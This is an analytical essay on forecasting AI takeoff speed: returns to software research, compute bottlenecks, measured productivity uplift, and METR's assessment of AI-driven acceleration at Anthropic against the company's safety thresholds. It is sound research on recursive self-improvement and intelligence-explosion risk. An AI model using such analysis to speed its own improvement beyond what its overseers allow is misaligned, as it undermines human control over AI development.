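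Eth and Davidson think studies of training efficiency underestimate r because they leave out two kinds of progress. Counting improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, might double r, and counting software that lets AI do something new might double it again. Eth and Davidson therefore guess that r is between 1 and 4, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, and the supply would not grow during a software intelligence explosion. They estimate a 30–60% chance of such an explosion if companies fully automate AI research, hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene.

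Each of these corrections is a guess, and its size is around a factor of two, as large as the gap between the chess and language-model estimates. The data rule out a very low or very high past r reasonably well, but we can't tell from them whether r will be above or below 1 in the future.

### From r to the length of takeoff

To turn r into a duration, a forecaster also needs to know how fast progress is when acceleration begins and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Eth and Davidson base their starting speed on the number of AI researchers a company could run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that number to reach millions within a few years. From this they guess that efficiency, which was doubling about every six months,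 would double every one or two months, or every month if new capabilities count too. The one-month figure is illustrative and was not estimated from data.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) had already presented a broader model, in which training compute and software efficiency together determine what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Automating more tasks increases output, which pays for more chips, and speeds up research, which improves both chips and software. AI can then do still more tasks. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three, and an 80% chance of less than ten.

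This takeoff starts when people still do most research, much earlier than the one in *AI 2027*, so the two durations are not directly comparable. It also includes hardware, where the historical returns are higher. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because practice and larger scale also made factories cheaper to run.

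Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy and adds investors, who decide how much output to spend on chips and research instead of consuming it. GATE also assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. These features make it better suited to questions about investment and economic growth than to the few months after a company automates its own research.

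In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most direct estimate for the months after full automation. They simulate software progress with returns to research effort (r) that have a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and that fall as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress does. The 60% is slightly higher than the even odds that Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier reported from Davidson.

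Davidson and Houlden count a year of recent progress as roughly a tenfold gain in effective compute, so three years is a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. In the first table, where the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about six months at their median r. If the first doubling took two months, all ten would take slightly more than a year. The starting speed can therefore determine whether three years of progress happen within one year, even if r is well known.

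The estimated limit on software efficiency is even more speculative. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate research, based on asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. In the discussion of the paper, one author agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Widening the range would mostly affect the 20% figure, because a takeoff that covers ten years of progress needs far more room for improvement than one that covers three.

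Training time is another limit that r leaves out. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each run is 25% shorter, they would fit into eight months. A company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, leaving less for improving the models. Davidson estimated with a separate toy model that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

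### Can AI labor replace experiments?

All these estimates of r come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. In that case, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than the historical r implies.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input, such as research labor, can replace another, such as chips. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research speed, however many researchers there are. In the standard formula, when labor and chips start out equally important, the maximum speed is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original. That is 2 times when σ is 0.5, about 30 times when it is 0.83, and about 500,000 times when it is 0.95. So even if σ is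 below 1, the limit could be low enough to severely restrict the speedup or too high to matter.

The main attempt to measure σ, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), produced opposite results under two models. It estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative cost of the two changed. In the baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion could go ahead without more chips. The alternative model measures compute by how many experiments near the size of a leading model it can support, and the same chips support fewer as leading models grow. This measure lowers the estimate of σ to about zero, which means that extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

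The data cannot show which model is right, because the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments of that size. The data also cover only four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to construct their own measures of research compute and wages. They plan to run randomized trials, which could be much more informative. For example, a company could give some teams more chips and others more help from AI, then compare the results.

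Many calculations set σ to 1, including the one in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) and Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, which gave labor a weight of 0.55. This puts no ceiling on research speed, but it makes an explosion harder. With that weight, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.5, instead of 2. If r is measured against labor and compute together, it has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would take about 22% longer than the last.

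But better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If it halves the amount per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many. Labor and experiments then both double, and the threshold returns to 1. The disagreement about chips is therefore largely about whether useful experiments can shrink as software improves or must grow with the best models.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think AI experiments could become smaller. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Research on prompts and tools needs few large experiments, and the field might shift toward such methods if labor became abundant while chips stayed scarce.

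They also see reasons for doubt. If a future model is far more capable than GPT-3, researchers may learn little about how to improve it from experiments at the scale of GPT-3, even if those experiments use almost no computing power. In the past, each increase in computing power also gave researchers a new scale to work at, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale.

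Gundlach and colleagues found more direct evidence for this in 2025 by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Counting only the scale-independent part would give an r of about 0.1, which is an underestimate because companies already work at large scale and could still discover new methods that suit it. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the historical growth in efficiency would disappear if computing power stopped growing.

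If the number of chips stays fixed during takeoff, this evidence favors the lower half of Eth and Davidson's adjusted range. But companies will probably keep buying chips during takeoff, which weakens the objection, especially if takeoff lasts years.

### Efficiency and new capabilities

Measuring all research labor in one unit implies that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli points out the odd result that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding researchers may not make up for missing ability, so running more copies of an AI that can't do part of the job may not help.

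Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that all have to be done. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power can do on the tasks AI can handle, and capability is the share of tasks it can handle. Each has its own returns to research effort, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers have to cover more tasks.

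The human bottleneck can be quite loose. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then with unlimited AI labor research could go at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as fast, where σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another. With no substitution, automating 90% of the tasks gives a ceiling of 10, the same as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses GATE's value of 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 370.

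To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. Software accounts for a little under half of the growth in time horizon, and more computing power for the rest. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.2. The efficiency returns are 1.07, as in the earlier table.

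In simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty, both returns are above 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, capability grows fast enough but efficiency does not. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments, so it doesn't address the objection about compute.

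Eth and Davidson treat rapid progress in capabilities as a reason to double r, because they measure software by how much it helps with research. Tadepalli argues that new abilities can't compensate for slow efficiency progress, so r stays close to 1 however quickly AI learns new tasks. This disagreement matters most for AI with better research taste than any human. Tadepalli's theory would count better taste as an efficiency gain on a task AI can already do, but the data behind the estimate measure the falling cost of reaching a fixed test score, and would mostly miss it. This is a good reason to think 1.07 is too low if superhuman taste turns out to be possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly treats efficiency-based models as roughly a lower limit, because AI researchers could always work on making AI more intelligent instead.

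Measuring intelligence directly creates a different problem, because the units are arbitrary. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. A forecaster can make progress appear to accelerate just by choosing another scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid part of this problem by asking how an increase on a particular scale affects research. They describe AI progress as a network of links and multiply the strengths of the links around each loop. If 1% better algorithms made AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI made research 0.8% faster, the loop's strength would be 0.4. They then add the direct effect of better algorithms on the difficulty of finding more. If the total is above 1,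 progress sustains its own acceleration.

They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents. The ratio of these two figures, about 0.6, plays the same role as r but describes a time when humans still do much of the work. They think the effect of each point has been growing, so the ratio could still pass 1.

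The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, a calibration that Whitfill and Cunningham call "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They are least certain about the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, which also matters most for takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and adds that a company could cross it before any acceleration was visible.

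### How different are the multiplier models?

We can calculate r from the numbers in the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, although the forecast doesn't use r itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 15 years of research up to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and their human-only times give the totals for the superhuman coder (SC), the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The implied r for each step is the number of times the progress multiplier doubles divided by the number of times total research doubles.

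| Step | Total research, in years | Multiplier | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 11 to 15 | 5 to 25 | 5.2 |
| SAR to SIAR | 15 to 34 | 25 to 250 | 2.8 |
| SIAR to ASI | 34 to 129 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.6 |

From SC to SIAR the average is about 3.5. This is near the top of the 1–4 range that Eth and Davidson considered before allowing for fixed chips, well above that range's geometric midpoint of 2, and about three times the median of 1.2 that Davidson later used with Houlden. The very high value for the first step is easier to defend than the others, because AI takes over people's work during that step, and r for a fully automated company doesn't include that effect.

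After SAR, the implied r averages about 2. The following times are based on the forecast's starting multiplier of 25 and its 114 remaining years of human research, but the multiplier grows at the rate implied by each r.

| r | SAR to ASI | Multiplier at ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1,850 |
| 1.2 | 13 months | 330 |
| 0.8 | 19 months | 140 |
| 0.5 | 28 months | 73 |

Even an r of 0.5 gives a takeoff of a little over two years. The 114 years amount to only about three doublings of the research already done, which is too few for the returns to make an enormous difference. Lowering the starting multiplier from 25 to 5 would change the estimate more than moving between any two rows of the table, since it would make the takeoff in every row five times as long.

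The returns matter far more if ASI is much further away. If reaching it takes a thousand times as much total research as reaching SAR did, takeoff with the same starting multiplier would last about seven months at an r of 2, nine years at 0.8 and 37 years at 0.5.

Although their results differ, the two methods use the same law of diminishing returns, and both depend on a judgment about how fast fully automated research would be at the start. They differ in how they estimate the growth in speed after that. The economists extrapolate from past gains in efficiency, most of which made AI cheaper without making it better at research. The multiplier forecast extrapolates from differences between human researchers, which are closer to research taste but are estimated from the opinions of a few people.

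The methods have also become more similar. In the AI Futures Model, the ratio m/β is the equivalent of r for the feedback loop in research taste, and Lifland's median values put it at about 0.78. His figure covers only taste, while Davidson's 1.2 covers all research labor, so the lower number doesn't imply that Lifland expects a slower takeoff. But both medians are now close enough to the threshold that modest errors in the data can change whether the forecast takeoff on fixed chips speeds up or slows down.

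## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder was a guess when Kokotajlo and Lifland published it in April 2025. AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, so researchers can start to check such guesses. If coding agents slightly less capable than a superhuman coder have not sped up a company's progress, 5 is probably too high. If they have already made software progress two or three times as fast, 5 could be too low.

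Researchers can check only the low end of the scale by observation. Data on current systems can't show directly whether an AI far better than any human would make progress 250 or 2,000 times faster. Even at the low end, the evidence is indirect, because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI for comparison. Researchers can run experiments on individual workers, but their productivity affects a company's progress only indirectly. Or they can measure the whole company's progress and try to estimate how much of any change AI caused.

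### Individual productivity

METR ran the best-known experiment in the first half of 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

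The slowdown is a poor guide to late 2026 because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code they already knew well. Their mistake about their own speed will probably stay relevant for longer. They believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but AI had become useful enough to interfere with the measurement. A randomized trial requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI. If they decline to take part, or withhold the tasks where they most want AI's help, the remaining tasks are the ones where AI helps least. Some developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how many hours each task took. METR therefore warned in its February 2026 progress report that the new data are unreliable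 and that the true speedup is probably larger than measured.

METR resorted to a survey, published in May 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates, because someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take has not done ten times as much useful work.

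Looking back, the same respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The trial in which AI slowed developers down was under way in March 2025. The two groups had different jobs, so both results could be right, but the survey respondents may well have the same bias that METR found among the developers.

The highest estimates come from Anthropic.

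| Who and when | What they estimated or METR measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Measured speed with AI | 0.84 times |
| The same developers | Their own estimate of speed | 1.25 times |
| METR's survey, 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR's survey, 2026 | Speed of work | 3 times |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | Productivity | 4 times |
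| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | Productivity | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | Productivity | About 12 times |

The figure for Mythos 5 follows from a report in The Indian Express that the October estimate was double the one staff had given for that model a few months earlier.

METR had doubted Anthropic's surveys before the numbers became this large. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered 16 people. METR also objected to how the questions were framed and how coarse the answer options were, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

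It is also unclear what "4 times as productive" meant to the people who said it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. A looser reading, in which people do their usual coding tasks in a quarter of the time, is much more plausible but would matter much less.

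Counting output avoids relying on self-reports. Kwa tried several calculations, one of which converted an eightfold rise in merged code into a researcher uplift of about 2.8. With every standard economic model, he got an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. This assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If the newer code is twice as wordy, output has risen only fourfold, and the 2.8 estimate falls to 2. If it is four times as wordy, the estimate falls to 1.4.

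Anthropic, which published the eightfold figure, warned in *When AI builds itself* that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's estimate is far below eight, so the warning doesn't contradict it. But nobody has published a measure of how wordy the code is, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR reject his assumptions and conclusion. His calculation makes a researcher uplift of around 2 in mid-2026 plausible but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

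### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second approach is to look at a whole company's progress. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR far more information than AI companies normally share. According to the passages quoted by thezvi, this included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 staff and worked closely with two researchers it believed knew the most about measuring acceleration at the company. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

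The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so an AI model can get a score without taking every test. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

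With the break at October 2025, the later line rises 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's more concrete statement of this result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

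Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher estimate because it could include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting two lines to the scores. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies by more than this when METR changes its method. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed.

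METR had not expected to find this. It explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's explanation in German.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more of it every year, but the growth rate had not risen, and steady growth in compute would give steady progress on the index. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is much less sure of this number and thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez summarizes the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: a burst of hiring, a new source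 of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it lasted for a year.

Most of the argument for the 80% is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that describing what drives the speedup would give other companies a roadmap. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

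Outsiders can debate the 1.9 because METR published the graph behind it, but they have little way to check the 80%. The 80% deserves some weight because METR had access to the redacted evidence and had expected a smaller effect. But METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's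 early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

### From a faster pace to a progress multiplier

The first step in turning a pace of 1.9 into a progress multiplier is to remove the causes other than AI:

pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

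The AI Futures Project also estimates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, starting from METR's doubled pace and 80% guess (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Starting from exactly 2 instead of 1.9 would give 1.8 by the formula above. Another reasonable method, splitting the acceleration into factors that multiply together, gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 or 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.7 for AI's part, so the choice of method hardly matters at this level.

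The two inputs matter far more. The last column of the table also assumes that software and training compute each contributed half of progress before the acceleration, as in the earlier example of a laboratory with faster coding. AI's contribution then has to come entirely through software, so software progress has to speed up by more than total progress.

| Measured pace | Pace due to AI, if AI caused half the gain | Pace due to AI, if AI caused 80% | Progress multiplier, if AI caused 80% |
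|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The central estimate is a progress multiplier of about 2.4 for AI that still works mainly as an assistant to human researchers. This fits well with the guess in *Takeoff Forecast* that a superhuman coder would give a multiplier of 5. At the top of METR's range, the multiplier would already be close to 5, and that guess would look too low. At the bottom, it would be 1.5, which fits with the guess only if current systems are still far from a superhuman coder.

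The newer AI Futures Model did worse. Less than three months before METR's report, the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. This is the clearest case so far of a measurement contradicting a research-multiplier model, and the model had underestimated the speed of progress. The group's forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier.

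A measured speedup is also evidence in the dispute over how much the supply of chips limits AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. A moderate rise on the index came with a large rise in useful labor, so the first stage has turned out much stronger than he thought. For the second stage, Anthropic's experience rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, which is that faster growth in labor achieves almost nothing unless the supply of chips also grows faster.

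In the earlier formula, the elasticity of substitution σ limits how far labor alone can speed up research, so a progress multiplier implies a rough minimum for σ. If labor and chips start out equally important, a multiplier of 2.4 requires a σ of at least 0.56. The multiplier of 1.5 at the bottom of METR's range requires only about 0.37. Either value is inconsistent with the near-zero estimate from one of Whitfill and Wu's two models, unless better software has also greatly reduced the compute that experiments need.

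But σ could be 0.6 and still prevent a software intelligence explosion, since the limit would then be slightly below 3. Davidson makes the same point without the formula, saying he always found bottleneck views most plausible when the chip shortage starts to slow progress later. Anthropic's training runs also kept growing during the year, so its results can't show how fast algorithms would improve if training scale stayed fixed. Davidson moved only moderately toward expecting an explosion, but much more strongly toward expecting AI to automate research soon.

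The same reasoning can be used in reverse, to infer researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires software progress to be roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiment compute are equally important and combine in the standard way, labor has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift in productivity has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate of the uplift for October 2026 is about 10 times, though very uncertain, and she notes that it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

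The match is encouraging but not strong evidence. Without the last adjustment, an uplift of 12 gives a progress multiplier of 12^0.5 ≈ 3.5 and makes overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If labor has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.1 and overall progress is 1.6 times as fast. If staff overestimate themselves as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true uplift is 8, and overall progress is 1.9 times as fast at the original weight. All three estimates of overall progress are within METR's range, so the self-reports would still appear to confirm the measurement after almost any plausible correction.

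Cotra's calculation is more useful for showing what a doubled pace would require. A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and coding done in one day. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would get in one another's way. If such an uplift seems implausible for Anthropic in 2026, that is a reason to doubt the 1.9, the 80%, or the assumption that labor and compute matter equally.

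### Other explanations for the faster pace

The ratio of 1.9 could be too high because the earlier pace was unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the total speedup would be 1.45 times, and AI alone would account for a speedup of less than 1.4 times.

Epoch AI's public index, which tracks the best model from any company, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The internal and public scores are not directly comparable because few benchmarks connect them. Still, Anthropic's earlier pace seems to have been ordinary for the industry, which counts against the idea that the baseline was slow.

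If Anthropic has gained 29 points a year since October 2025 while the public record has continued to rise at about 14, some of the difference may come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can copy ideas others have already tested, and would speed up even if its AI did no research. Some of the difference must come from the unreleased models, which are missing from the public index. The published data don't show how much each factor contributes.

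The choice of benchmarks is harder to dismiss. The AECI consists mostly of tasks that a computer can check, which are the easiest kind to train AI on. If companies have shifted their training toward these tasks, scores could rise faster without a similar improvement in the messy work that makes up most jobs. METR accepts that this may inflate its estimate, although it also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

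In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work is large and growing. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed, so this evidence can't settle what happened there. But the evidence does make it more likely that the 1.9 overstates the acceleration in the abilities that matter for automating research.

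Benchmarks are also getting worse at the top of the range. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

A third possibility is that Anthropic had one large success and then returned to its old pace. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of earlier models. Todd noted that it looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, although outside analysts thought it was on trend in the public index. Someone looking only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump and no lasting change in slope.

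The unreleased models' results keep rising steeply after the jump, which makes that reading difficult. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, refitted METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a change of slope. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos was available. On this account, a one-off gain explains perhaps a quarter or a third of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the remaining acceleration, it made progress about 1.5 times as fast.

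These refits use the same few models as the original and have wide error bars, so they can't show which shape is right. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would mean the pace was still increasing, rather than having made a one-off gain.

Some causes of a lasting change in slope would also run out. Companies have moved a growing share of their training compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. dprkay thinks this share may now be too high to double again. Davidson likewise attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning making progress easier. If so, each unit of research effort produces more progress than before, which strengthens the feedback loop while it lasts but doesn't result from AI doing research.

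Hiring is a weaker explanation for the doubled pace. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring quickly before October 2025, so the baseline includes staff growth. Hiring could explain the doubling only if staff grew much faster than before or the new people were much better. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

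### Google DeepMind and the public trend

Decrypt reported in October 2026, under the headline *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

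This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, and it shows that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of progress. It doesn't refute METR's result, since the two companies have different models and may use them differently. Also, no outside group with access comparable to METR's checked it. Anthropic's own August report understated its acceleration, and DeepMind could have made the same mistake.

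Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI began to make a difference only with the newest models, or if its help merely offset the growing difficulty of research. The interview contained no numbers, so it can't show whether either explanation is right, whereas the October report included at least some measurement.

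The public index is also ambiguous. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI compares seven kinds of curve, including a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and older models, and several curves that bend upward. The separate lines matter because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a large improvement around the end of 2024. Someone who fits a smooth curve through that change could mistake the arrival of one new method for a feedback loop.

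In November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. A five-point gain would take about four months at the earlier rate. Two models above the trend could be the start of an industry-wide acceleration or just an unusually good month. Public data will become more informative as companies release the models that METR saw, or their successors.

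### Tracking a scenario

Forecasters can also compare observations with a detailed scenario. *AI 2027* describes the world month by month, so readers can check its predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and AI use as each date passes. A grading in August 2026, 16 months after the scenario was published, put actual progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. If this means that the world was 70 to 90% of the way through those 16 months of the scenario, it was about two to five months behind.

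Three months later, on a different measure, they were ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the scenario predicted AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast five months later, in about April 2027. Naam uses the length of real tasks at OpenAI and finds that AI is far behind the scenario and falling further back. All three could be right, because they grade different predictions. A single percentage for the whole scenario therefore depends on which predictions the graders choose and how they weight them.

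The predictions about acceleration are the most relevant to takeoff speed. A forecaster could be right about revenue and benchmark scores in 2026 by extending the trends of 2024, whatever they believed would happen after AI takes over research. The speedup from AI is the first step in the feedback loop, so if it had stayed near zero while AI wrote most of the code, the rest of the scenario would be hard to defend.

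Scenario tracking is also useful because *AI 2027* made its predictions in advance, so nobody can adjust what it predicted for a given month. METR, by contrast, had to choose a baseline and a break date for Anthropic after much of the data existed. The weakness of scenario tracking is that the most important predictions come last. The scenario's superhuman coder is due in March 2027, and at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Until then, even if every prediction proved correct, that would not test the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 that produce a one-year takeoff.

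## Extrapolating trends in capabilities, uplift and revenue

A forecaster who wants a date for automated research doesn't have to model how research works. It may be enough to take a quantity that has grown steadily for years and extend it. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, decides what value counts as the milestone, and reads off the date. If the measure grows exponentially,

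time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone value / present value).

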